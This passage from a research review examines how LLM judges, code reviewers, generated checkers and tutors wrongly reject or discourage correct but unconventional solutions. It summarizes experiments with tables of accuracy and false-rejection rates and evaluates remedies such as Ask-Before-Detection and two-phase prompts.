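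| Judge | Accuracy, correct reference | Accuracy, incorrect reference | False rejections of 50, own solution | False rejections of 50, correct reference | False rejections of 50, incorrect reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 60% | 11 | 9 | 36 |
| Gemma3-27B | 93% | 51% | 14 | 7 | 44 |
| Frontier model | 92% | 81% | 9 | 8 | 15 |

With an incorrect reference, Gemma3-27B rejected 88% of the correct solutions, and its overall accuracy was no better than chance. The frontier model was much less affected, but its false rejections still nearly doubled.

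The judges had instructions never to flag a different but valid approach, to give the student the benefit of the doubt, and to treat a solution as almost always correct if its final answer matches the reference's. When the reference is wrong, a correct solution usually fails that comparison, and the judge then looks for a mistake. The rejections here and in the physics experiment probably have more to do with the disagreement over the answer than with an unfamiliar method. Judging an alternative solution against a conventional reference is a different case, because the two reach the same answer by different methods.

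A judge's own solution did less harm than a deliberately wrong reference, although it was often wrong too. Qwen3-32B solved only 65% of the problems but rejected only 11 of the 50 correct solutions, probably because correct student solutions belong mostly to easier problems, which the judge can also solve. With the supplied references, it rejected 18% of correct solutions when the reference was right and 72% when it was wrong. If the same rates applied when it used its own solutions, 11 rejections would mean that it had solved about 93% of the problems that had correct student solutions.

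Wrong references also affected what the student models learned. The training method normally uses a judge's own solution as a reference only if its final answer is correct. When Han and colleagues removed this check, the trained models' average mathematics scores fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points with Qwen3-32B or Gemma3-27B as the judge. Scores fell by less than a point with the frontier model, presumably because it solved 93% of the test problems and so produced few wrong references.

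### References that come with a score

In open-ended tasks, the score attached to a reference answer can change the verdict. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked five models to score answers to general instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. Some prompts included a reference answer labeled with a score. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing the references for scores 1 to 4 and checking that each deserved its score.

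When the reference answer had a score below 5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B shifted their scores for other answers toward that score. If the reference had a 3, for instance, the judge tended to give other answers a 3 as well. Full-mark references did not have this effect and gave the closest agreement with human scores, so Li, Dou and colleagues recommend using only full-mark references.

Even a full-mark reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores compared with no reference, depending on the model and the dataset. Many of these changes must have been improvements, since agreement with the human scores generally rose. The experiment used a five-point scale for chat answers, which is very different from judging a step of arithmetic, and it did not vary the method of a correct answer. Its results are still a reason to be careful with samples of average work, a common marking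 aid, because a judge may treat the sample's grade as the expected one.

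## Methods for reducing the bias

A reference solution helps most when it uses the same method as the work under review, but teachers rarely have one for an unexpected method. Li and colleagues' procedure, Ask-Before-Detection, therefore has the model write the reference solution. The procedure turns each step of a pupil's solution into a question, answers the questions from the problem statement, and compares the pupil's steps with the answers. Other researchers pick the closest match from a collection of human solutions, or tell the judge to accept valid alternatives.

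### Ask-Before-Detection step by step

The model first separates the problem's conditions from its question. In the election problem, the conditions are that 100 people voted, A got 20% of the votes, B got 50% more votes than A, and C got the rest. The question is how many votes C got.

For each step of the pupil's solution, the model then summarizes the conclusion and writes a question that the conclusion would answer. It adds the original question to the end of this list. A new prompt gives the model the conditions and the questions but not the pupil's solution, so it has to work out each quantity itself. Its answers together form the reference solution. Finally, the model receives the problem, the pupil's solution and the reference solution, and names any faulty step and the type of error.

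The published diagram of the procedure shows questions about the conventional election solution next to answers that suit the alternative one. Worked by hand for the alternative solution, the example looks like this:

| Step in the solution | Question | Fresh answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | How many times as many votes as A did B get? | 30 / 20 = 1.5 |
| 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 | What share of all the votes did B get? | 30 / 100 = 0.3 |
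| 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | What share did A and B get together? | 50 / 100 = 0.5 |
| 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | What share did C get? | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 100 × 0.5 = 50 | How many votes did C get? | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| None (the original question) | How many votes did C get? | 50 |

Some of these answers count votes while the solution uses shares. The procedure allows this because the reference has to find the same quantities as the solution but may calculate them differently. Here all the quantities agree, so the model should accept every step. If the third step read 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, the question and its answer would stay the same, and the answer would no longer match the step, which would reveal the error.

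The procedure can also handle the break-even argument in the merchant problem. The question would be what percentage the gadgets' price must rise for them to earn as much as the jewelry, and the answer is 1.5625%. The conventional solution does not include this rate, so a judge cannot check that step by comparing the two solutions.

### Errors that pass into the reference

The model answers the questions without seeing the pupil's solution. This is an advantage over asking a model to correct the pupil's work, where Srivatsa and colleagues found that one model often left the first error in place. But the questions come from the pupil's solution, so they can contain its errors. The table uses invented questions for the leaf problem to show how this could happen with each type of planted error.

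| Error in the solution | Possible question | Fresh answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation: 5 × 11 = 50 | How far do 11 gusts blow the leaf? | 55 feet | Exposes the error |
| Reference: 10 gusts instead of 11 | How far do 10 gusts blow the leaf? | 50 feet | Confirms the faulty step |
| Missing first step | None about the gusts | None | Leaves nothing to compare |
| Hallucination: an extra wind | How far has the leaf gone after the last wind? | 43 feet, if the model accepts the wind | Confirms the faulty step |

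In the second case, detecting the error depends on how the question is worded. "How far do the gusts blow the leaf?" would reveal the error, because the answer is 55 feet. The questions should therefore ask for a quantity in the story without repeating the pupil's numbers, as those in the published example do. The original question at the end of the list reveals the hallucination, because its answer is 33 feet and the solution ends at 43. It can't reveal the reference error, which leaves the final answer unchanged. Real pupils usually carry an error forward, so the original question may be more useful in a classroom than in the experiment.

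The missing step is harder to detect. A model may fill it in while answering a later question, for instance by writing 5 × 11 = 55 before subtracting 22. If it doesn't, the reference omits the same step as the solution.

The method also depends on the model's ability to solve the problem. If a solution requires answering five questions and the model answers each correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 90% of its references will be entirely right. At 90% accuracy per question, only about 59% will be. Li and colleagues expect less capable models to write accurate references too, which is plausible for school problems, but they do not report how often the references were right. A wrong reference could do real harm, as false reference solutions did in the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues.

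### Results in the four conditions

Li and colleagues tested the ten general models with the plain prompt, chain-of-thought prompting, Ask-Before-Detection, and the last two combined. The table shows mean accuracy in percent and the mean accuracy gap in percentage points for the five large and five small models. The mean gaps are averages of the published gaps, so rounding can make them differ by 0.1 points from the differences between the accuracies beside them.

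| Condition | Large, conventional | Large, alternative | Large, gap | Small, conventional | Small, alternative | Small, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 53.5 | 45.5 | 8.0 | 31.3 | 26.0 | 5.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 62.4 | 56.3 | 6.1 | 45.6 | 40.2 | 5.4 |
| Ask-Before-Detection | 64.9 | 59.5 | 5.4 | 43.8 | 37.2 | 6.7 |
| Both | 68.7 | 65.2 | 3.5 | 52.1 | 46.1 | 5.9 |

The small models' gap with the plain prompt is 5.7 if one ignores the sign of Llama-3.1-8B's gap, as in the published table. No remedy closed the gap under either calculation.

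With both remedies, accuracy on alternative solutions rose by about 20 points for large and small models. The small models improved just as much on conventional solutions, so their gap between the two stayed the same. A pupil with an unusual solution would still be far better off with the remedies. Ask-Before-Detection doubled GPT-4o mini's accuracy on alternative solutions, from 18.4% to 37.8%, even though the model's gap widened from 8.8 to 11.0 points.

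A gap can also shrink without much benefit. With both remedies, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a gap of only 0.1 points, but it scored about 24% on both sets, not far above the 20% it would get by accepting every solution. Qwen2.5-72B's gap fell from 7.5 to 2.4 points with Ask-Before-Detection, partly because its accuracy on conventional solutions dropped by 0.9 points.

The fall from 8.0 to 3.5 points for the large models is encouraging, but the pooled score can't show whether they rejected fewer correct solutions.

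#### Chain-of-thought as the cheaper remedy

Chain-of-thought prompting adds one instruction to the plain prompt, telling the model to write out its thinking about the solution before judging it. For the small models, this raised accuracy on both sets by about 14 points, slightly more than Ask-Before-Detection did.

Ask-Before-Detection narrowed the gap more than chain-of-thought in three of the five large general models, and Li and colleagues conclude that it does so in most of the advanced models. The exceptions were GPT-4o, where chain-of-thought cut the gap from 9.5 to 4.1 points and Ask-Before-Detection cut it only to 9.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where chain-of-thought did slightly better. If the items are independent, the standard error of a change in one model's gap is about three points, so the averages of 6.1 and 5.4 points do not establish which remedy is better.

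Ask-Before-Detection also takes more computation, because the model produces three intermediate texts before it judges the solution. A fair comparison would give chain-of-thought the same amount of computation, for example by taking a majority vote over several verdicts, but Li and colleagues did not run one.

#### Comparison with a supplied reference

The matching reference raised the large models' mean accuracy on alternative solutions from 45.5% to 75.9%. Ask-Before-Detection without chain-of-thought raised it from 45.5% to 59.5%, a little under half as large a gain.

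A teacher who already has a conventional solution might do better to use it as the reference. With that reference, the large models averaged 54.5% on alternative solutions, five points below Ask-Before-Detection, but 76.3% on conventional ones, 11 points above it. At those rates, about 70% of a class would have to use alternative methods before Ask-Before-Detection gave more correct verdicts overall. This comparison overstates the benefit of the conventional reference, because the reference in the experiment was almost identical to the conventional solutions. Using a conventional reference is also less fair, because it favours pupils who used the method the teacher expected.

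Li and colleagues suggest that the small models' gap did not close because those models reason too weakly to make full use of a reference. But matching references reduced the same models' mean gap to 2.6 points, so the models may instead have written poor questions or answers. This evidence is inconclusive because a matching reference is also easier to use than a generated one. Having a large model write the references and a small one judge the solutions would settle the question.

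#### Two errors in one solution

Li and colleagues also planted two errors in each of 100 conventional and 100 alternative solutions, and tested the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The three large models found the first error 43% of the time on average with the plain prompt, 61% with chain-of-thought, 70% with Ask-Before-Detection and 75% with both. Overall detection rates were lower, at 35% with the plain prompt and 53% with both methods. The published scores combine the two kinds of solution, so they don't measure the accuracy gap between them.

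### Choosing among several reference solutions

Many solutions to well-known competition problems have already been posted, so a judge can look for one that resembles the work it is grading. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a grader for olympiad proofs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum and had the model group them by their two to five main ideas. Two solutions go in the same group only if they use the same ideas in the same order.

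To grade a proof, the model lists the proof's main ideas and picks the group of solutions that matches them for the longest stretch from the beginning. It breaks a solution from that group into steps, divides seven points among the steps, and grades the proof against this marking scheme. The groups, steps and marking scheme do not depend on the new proof, so the grader can prepare them once and reuse them.

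Mahdavi and colleagues compared versions of the grader on two sets of proofs written by language models. One came from MathArena, a site that publishes human-graded attempts at recent competitions, and the other covered 90 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. The table shows each version's average distance from the human grade on the seven-point scale.

| Version of the grader | MathArena | Shortlist |
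|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Most similar reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference and plain marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| More points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Points for intermediate results reached | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Last two schemes combined | 1.50 | 1.36 |

The similar reference alone helped only slightly, and the marking scheme produced most of the improvement. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's o3. Its average error was 1.68 points with no help, 1.33 with a reference, 1.07 with a marking scheme and 0.96 with both. The study's human experts had used the same marking schemes, which gave the schemes an advantage, and o3's error rose when newly generated ones replaced them.

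No version of RefGrader used a dissimilar reference, so the comparison doesn't show whether matching the reference to the proof matters. Mahdavi and colleagues also didn't report separate results for proofs that take an unusual route. Their single-call grader's main error was scoring incomplete proofs too high. It already gave the correct shortlist proofs 6 or 7 points, so a better reference could prevent few false rejections.

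Using a posted solution as the reference has an advantage over Ask-Before-Detection, because a reference written by someone else can't inherit the pupil's error. But the method needs a posted solution that resembles the new one. An original proof gets the nearest match, which may use a different method. The forum posts may also contain mistakes. The prompt for sorting them keeps any attempt at a solution, including possibly incorrect ones, although Mahdavi and colleagues describe their references as correct and the grading prompt presents the reference as guaranteed to be right.

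The grading rules are stricter with unusual methods than with expected ones. A proof that follows the reference can earn partial credit for an incomplete idea. A proof based on an alternative idea earns nothing unless it develops that idea completely, "even if the core insight is correct", and it must not contradict the key facts in the reference. This strictness makes sense for a judge that can't easily tell how close an unfamiliar argument is to success, but it also builds a preference for the expected method into the grading. Awarding points for intermediate results, however the proof reaches them, is a better approach, and this version had the lowest error on MathArena.

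### Instructions to accept other methods

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge that the reference is not the only valid solution. Such instructions are already common. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt explicitly allows valid derivations that differ from the reference, and the prompt in the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues did the same.

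Li and colleagues' plain prompt also included an instruction to be tolerant, but the large models still had a mean gap of 8 points, so the instruction doesn't remove the gap. It may reduce the gap, but this experiment can't show whether it does, because every condition with a published prompt included the instruction.

Ma and colleagues varied the instructions given to three judges, which graded 435 proofs with the same references and marking schemes. The flexible instruction allowed a judge to match a valid alternative argument to equivalent points in the scheme, while the strict one required it to follow the scheme literally and penalize departures. The table gives the average error and the bias in points out of seven, and a positive bias means the judge was too generous. Rank agreement measures how well the judge ordered the proofs of each problem, with 1 as a perfect score.

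| Judge and instruction | Average error | Bias | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| o3, strict | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini, flexible | 1.37 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini, strict | 1.27 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, flexible | 1.34 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strict | 1.23 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. The table suggests a simpler explanation. The strict instruction lowered every judge's grades by about a third of a point, which brought the two generous judges closer to the experts and moved o3 further away. It also made all three judges slightly worse at ordering the proofs. If the only problem is generosity, subtracting a constant from the grades would fix it without penalizing unusual methods. However, the differences are small and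 may be partly due to chance.

In a later comparison, a strict prompt agreed most closely with human graders. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, needed a judge that was inexpensive to run to provide rewards while they trained a small model to write proofs. They tried five prompts with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 competition problems. For each solution, they calculated how far the model's grade was above or below its average for that problem, and compared this with the same figure for the human grades. The mean difference was 1.21 for a strict version of Ma and colleagues' prompt, 1.43 for the flexible version, and between 1.36 and 1.57 for the other three prompts.

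Strictness alone can't explain this result, because the prompt that told the judge to follow the marking scheme exactly had the worst score of the five, 1.57. The winning prompt is also less strict than its name suggests. It keeps the instruction to give a valid alternative method the points for equivalent steps, and it describes the reference as an anchor for "sufficiency, not exclusivity". But it drops the flexible version's ban on penalizing different lemmas or correct shortcuts, and it tells the judge to penalize omitted steps automatically. Some of these features make the judge more lenient and others make it stricter, so it is hard to know which of them helped.

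The line about the reference probably contributed little to this result, because the judge normally received only a marking scheme and no reference. Qu and colleagues added a reference in a separate test that used Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the standard, and the error rose slightly for all three judge settings. For the judge they chose, it rose from 1.19 to 1.26.

An average over all proofs can also hide serious errors on a few. Suppose each of the 22 problems has 20 proofs, and on two of the problems the judge gives one correct but unusual proof 0 instead of 7. If all its other grades are right, its mean difference is only about 0.03. A strict prompt could easily offset that by giving faulty proofs less credit, so the overall score can improve even if the judge wrongly rejects more unusual proofs.

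Strict wording in a grading prompt can make grading much less accurate. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) used language models to grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best configuration differed from the human grade by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, compared with 2.61 between two human graders. Adding a short "strict grader" introduction raised the error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 points. The researchers traced the increase to two sentences about withholding credit, not to the harsh tone.

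The exam study also found a remedy that Li and colleagues had avoided. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on about 3,900 graded answers almost removed the sensitivity to three harsh introductions. Li and colleagues doubted that fine-tuning would help with solutions unlike those in the training set. The exam study didn't test this, because it varied the instructions and not the students' methods. A study could test it by fine-tuning a judge on correct solutions that use several methods, then evaluating it on methods left out of the training.

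Some of these choices are for the teacher to make. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) offers a strict policy for exams that require a particular formal derivation, and a liberal one that credits valid ideas despite imperfect notation or wording. If the exam asks for a specific method, deducting points for using a different one is not a false rejection. The teacher needs to tell both the judge and the students which policy applies.

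### Tests on reasoning models

No one appears to have tested Ask-Before-Detection on a current reasoning model. These models write out their reasoning by default, so the fairest baseline for them is the chain-of-thought condition, in which the large models of 2024 still had a gap of about 6 points.

Models that reason by default can still reject valid unusual solutions. In Mazdarani and Toxtli's experiment with linear equations, three reasoning models rejected at least three-quarters of such solutions. One of them was GPT-OSS 20B, which Qu and colleagues used as their judge. The two studies used very different tasks and prompts, so the high rejection rate may not carry over to proofs, but it is a good reason to check how the judge grades unusual proofs.

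Extra stages may also help strong models less than weak ones. Ma and colleagues tried a two-stage judge that first decided whether a proof was correct and listed its errors, then assigned a grade. This reduced o4-mini's average error from 1.37 to 1.25 points but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Taking the median of five separate o3 grades worked better, with an error of 0.93. Ask-Before-Detection might still help a strong judge because, unlike the two-stage judge, it produces new evidence about the solution. Testing it on the 400 correct solutions from the paired experiment, with and without the generated references, would show whether it reduces false rejections.

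## Correct programs rejected by AI reviewers and generated tests

False rejections are easier to count for programs than for worked solutions. One specification usually has many correct programs, which may differ in algorithm, speed and layout, and researchers can check whether each one works by running it on test inputs instead of relying on another judge.

Tests can also reject correct programs. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a request to make Python type hints appear in diagrams drawn by the tool pylint. The tests import a helper function that the request never mentions, so a program that draws the right diagrams without that function fails. The example comes from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs used to compare models. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*,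 at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. The audit covered 27.6% of the collection, chosen because models often failed those problems, so the rate for the whole collection is probably lower. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a similar collection, SWE-bench Pro, are broken, some because of overly strict tests and others because of vague instructions or weak tests.

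### Official solutions that reviewers rejected

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models more than 700 correct Python programs, each with a description of what it should do. The programs came from HumanEval (164 short functions), MBPP (several hundred basic exercises) and QuixBugs (40 classic algorithms). When asked only for a yes or no, the models wrongly rejected between 20% and 48% of the programs, depending on the model and the collection.

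In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the same two researchers added a faulty version of each program and compared three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, explain | HumanEval, explain and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, explain | MBPP, explain and fix |
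|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

The prompt that asked for a fix led to more false rejections than the verdict-only prompt for every model on all three collections. Asking for an explanation but not a fix raised false rejections sharply for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B but lowered them for Mistral Small 3.1.

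Stricter reviewing caught few extra bugs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 4 faulty programs with the verdict-only prompt and none with the longest prompt, but with the longest prompt it also rejected 77 more correct programs.

Jin and Chen believe that asking a model for explanations and fixes leads it to assume that the code has a fault. The order of the steps in the longest prompt supports this. The model gives its verdict before it writes an explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. But the model has already read the whole prompt, and two of the three steps are instructions for dealing with a fault. Li and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped, but their models reasoned before giving a verdict, so the two results are compatible.

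The researchers sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by their main complaint. In 48.2%, the complaint was faulty logic, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% cited an invented requirement, 13.2% cited a supposed boundary error, such as a loop that stops one step early, and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation in 61 replies, and in 93% of these it rejected the program although its explanation supported accepting it.

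When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, its explanation gave the right symptom 98% of the time but the right type of bug only 59% of the time. Many of these replies would fail under Li and colleagues' scoring rule, which requires the right type of error.

The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the effect. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the HumanEval programs in the first study and 26% in the second. The second study also has two sets of results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval with the longest prompt, with rejection rates of 36% and 46%. Some rejections may also be fair, because a short task description can allow several reasonable behaviors and the official program implements only one.

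### Over-criticism without a measure of unusualness

Neither study measured how unusual the rejected programs were. The correct programs were the collections' reference solutions, so they correspond to the conventional solutions in the paired experiment. The results therefore show general over-criticism. The models may also have conformity bias, but testing for it would require correct programs that use other algorithms.

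These reference programs have been public for years, and many were probably in the models' training data. If so, that did not prevent the rejections. The list of complaints also doesn't show whether the models rejected programs for using an unexpected method, because it has no category for that. A model that rejected a program for its unusual algorithm would probably report a logic error.

Crupi and colleagues, who found that judges underrate human-written code, also examined false rejections by hand. In 19% of them, the judge misinterpreted a statement in the code. In others, it flagged code elements whose definitions it could not see, even ones from Java's standard library, or criticized something other than correctness. In a few cases, the judge had correctly rejected a faulty function that passed the tests.

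Some newer models rarely miss bugs but still reject many correct programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed matching correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

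### The two-phase prompt

Jin and Chen tried to reduce false rejections with a two-phase prompt that has the model analyze the requirement before looking for faults. In the first phase, the model lists what the program has to do, including edge cases and constraints. In the second, it marks each item as satisfied or not, then decides whether the program meets all the essential ones. The table compares the percentage of correct programs rejected with this prompt and with the verdict-only prompt.

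| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, two-phase | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, two-phase | QuixBugs, verdict only | QuixBugs, two-phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 28.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9 | 32.3 | 33.5 | 30.9 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 | 17.1 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The two-phase prompt reduced false rejections in seven of the nine comparisons, and the average fell from 34% to 29%. False rejections rose in the other two, by only one program for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on QuixBugs but by 15 percentage points for GPT-4o on MBPP. MBPP's descriptions are usually very short, so GPT-4o may have listed obligations that they don't state.

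The paper reports a 61-point improvement for GPT-4o on HumanEval, but the table shows 19.6 points. The larger figure matches the improvement over the prompt that asks for a fix, which is a much weaker baseline.

A second prompt had the model describe what the program should do, then what the code does, and compare the two. This prompt worked better on average, with a false rejection rate of 23%.

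But all the programs in this experiment were correct, so the results can't show whether the models understood them better or had become more lenient. The follow-up study included faulty programs, but the researchers did not test either prompt on them.

The same study tested a different remedy, which runs the model's own proposed fix. The procedure overturns the rejection if the original program passes the tests and behaves the same as the fix, or if only the fix fails. Across the five models, the average false rejection rate fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, while false acceptances rose slightly in most cases. But the procedure uses the tests supplied with HumanEval and MBPP, as well as tests written by GPT-4o. A reviewer who already has good tests can run them directly and needs the model's verdict less.

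### Superficial changes to correct programs

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, a benchmark presented at EACL 2026, tests whether judges react to features that don't affect what a program does. It contains 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs that people submitted to beginners' programming contests, divided equally among C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. The researchers removed all comments, then made six kinds of change. The judges had to reason before giving a verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct Python programs that each of four judges rejected.

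| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 20.3 | 35.8 | 51.0 |
| Comments misdescribe the task | 39.5 | 31.2 | 51.3 | 75.5 |
| Comment says a beginner wrote the code | 20.4 | 24.0 | 46.8 | 50.5 |
| Unused function added | 22.3 | 18.4 | 39.3 | 55.6 |
| Comment says an expert wrote the code | 15.4 | 18.7 | 36.8 | 53.8 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 12.7 | 15.7 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
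| Comment says the code is correct | 7.8 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 16.7 |

Comments that misdescribed the task caused the most false rejections. A human reviewer might also object to a comment that contradicts the code, but the judges had only to decide whether the program did its task. Comments that presented the author as a beginner also made most judges more likely to reject programs in all five languages, though the effect was smaller.

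These changes mostly affected how readily the judges rejected programs, and had less effect on how well they distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones. With misleading comments, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Python programs fell by 24 percentage points, while its rejection rate for incorrect ones rose by 19 points. Its average accuracy on the two groups fell only slightly, from 73.9% to 71.5%.

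The random variable names are also relevant to the idea that models reject code because its text is unfamiliar. Names of 24 random letters are very hard to predict, yet they usually made the judges more lenient. In a further test, random names of two or more letters made Gemini 2.0 Flash accept more programs, both correct and incorrect, and longer names had a stronger effect. One-letter names had the opposite effect.

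Gemini rejected more correct Python programs when asked to write test cases before its verdict, whether or not the programs contained misleading comments. The false rejection rate for unchanged programs rose from 20% to 36%. Misleading comments raised the rate by only 3 points with this prompt, compared with 11 without it.

All six changes leave the algorithm alone, so the benchmark does not test how judges treat an unusual method.

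### Checkers with requirements of their own

A language model can also write a program that judges solutions, which is useful when developers need automatic rewards for training. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write such checkers for 222 tasks. Some tasks require an agent to call the right software functions or change the state of a simulated service, such as a shop's order system, and others require it to repair code. The researchers then ran each checker on hidden examples, which included 1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 invalid ones in all.

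Every model's checkers judged invalid solutions more accurately than valid ones, accepting between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions and rejecting between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its checkers accepted 67% of the valid solutions and rejected 95% of the invalid ones. On the software repairs, the models' checkers accepted an average of only 40% of the valid solutions.

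One of these repairs concerned a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that made certain database queries refer to the wrong model. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. The rule also covered two files that can affect how tests run, so its purpose was probably to prevent cheating. But Django keeps ordinary code in files named `__init__.py`, and the task did not forbid changing them. All four valid solutions edited one of these files, so the checker rejected them without running them.

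GPT-6 Astra had tested the checker and seen it accept a correct repair and reject a wrong one. But it had placed its correct repair in another file, `query.py`, so the test did not trigger the faulty rule about file names. In a different agent program, the same model wrote a checker that protected the test files but allowed changes to ordinary code. This checker accepted all four valid solutions. Both checkers rejected all ten invalid ones, so the rule about file names gave no extra protection on these examples.

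The four valid solutions were the official repair and superficial variants of it, so the faulty checker rejected the conventional solution too. It was written to match the solution its author had imagined, which may differ from the usual one. Other checkers had similar rules. One omitted a permitted database query from its list of allowed actions, and another did not count headphones as an office item.

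Yin and colleagues traced 16 checkers from 12 tasks to such rules. They chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases do not show how common each kind of mistake is.

#### Alternative solutions in VerifierBench

The published counts allow a rough comparison between the 222 reference solutions and 504 valid alternatives that use a different implementation or sequence of actions. For 18 of the 19 models, the checkers rejected a larger share of the alternatives than of the reference solutions. The average difference was just under 4 percentage points. The difference was largest for GPT-6 Astra, where the checkers rejected 43% of the alternatives and 30% of the reference solutions. Changes in presentation alone had almost no effect on the rejection rate.

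Part of the higher rejection rate for alternative solutions comes from the mix of tasks rather than from conformity bias. In the nine models for which Yin and colleagues analyzed individual tasks, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. Such a checker treats reference and alternative solutions alike, but if its task has many alternatives, it raises the overall rejection rate for alternatives more than the rate for reference solutions.

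For GPT-6 Astra, only about 40 of the 545 false rejections came from other checkers. The alternative solutions had about 63 more rejections than if they had been rejected at the same rate as the reference solutions, so the mix of tasks must account for at least 23 of those 63. Comparing the two kinds of solution within each task would show how much of the difference remains.

### Tutors that steer students to another method

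A tutor can discourage a valid approach without calling it wrong. In *MUSE*, Cen and Sonkar (2026) simulated conversations about 150 programming problems, each with three valid solutions: a simple but slow brute-force one, a faster one and the most efficient one. The simulated student proposed one of the three, and another model classified which solution the tutor's reply encouraged.

In one conversation, the student has to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, and suggests comparing each number with all the later ones. The tutor, Llama 3.3 70B, replies that this is a good start but would be slow for long lists, then hints at storing the numbers already seen. The student finishes the original solution anyway, and the tutor confirms that it works.

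The table shows how often each tutor supported a student whose reasoning was sound. General advice that would suit any of the solutions counts as support. In the first column, the tutor suggests a solution before hearing the student's idea, and the student always proposes a different one. In the second, the tutor first asks for the student's approach.

| Tutor | Tutor responds first | Tutor asks first |
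|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.2% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38.0% | 50.7% |

Asking first helped three of the four tutors, but even then they steered students toward other methods in 41% to 54% of conversations. A tutor can recommend another method while accepting that the student's would work, so these are not false rejections. Steering can also be good teaching, since a faster algorithm may be worth learning. GPT-OSS 120B classified all the replies, including its own, and the hints were often subtle, so the exact percentages depend partly on that model's judgment.

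The tutors did not consistently steer toward the best algorithm. When their first reply suggested a particular solution, it was most often the brute-force one. After a student had finished, the tutors moved toward a more efficient solution more often than toward a less efficient one. In one setting, though, Gemma moved toward a less efficient solution in 25.6% of conversations even though the student's reasoning was sound.

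A direct test of conformity bias could use the same 450 solutions. Reviewers would judge whether a program based on each solution was correct, and running the programs would confirm the correctness labels. Comparing rejection rates within each problem would show whether reviewers reject less common methods more often.

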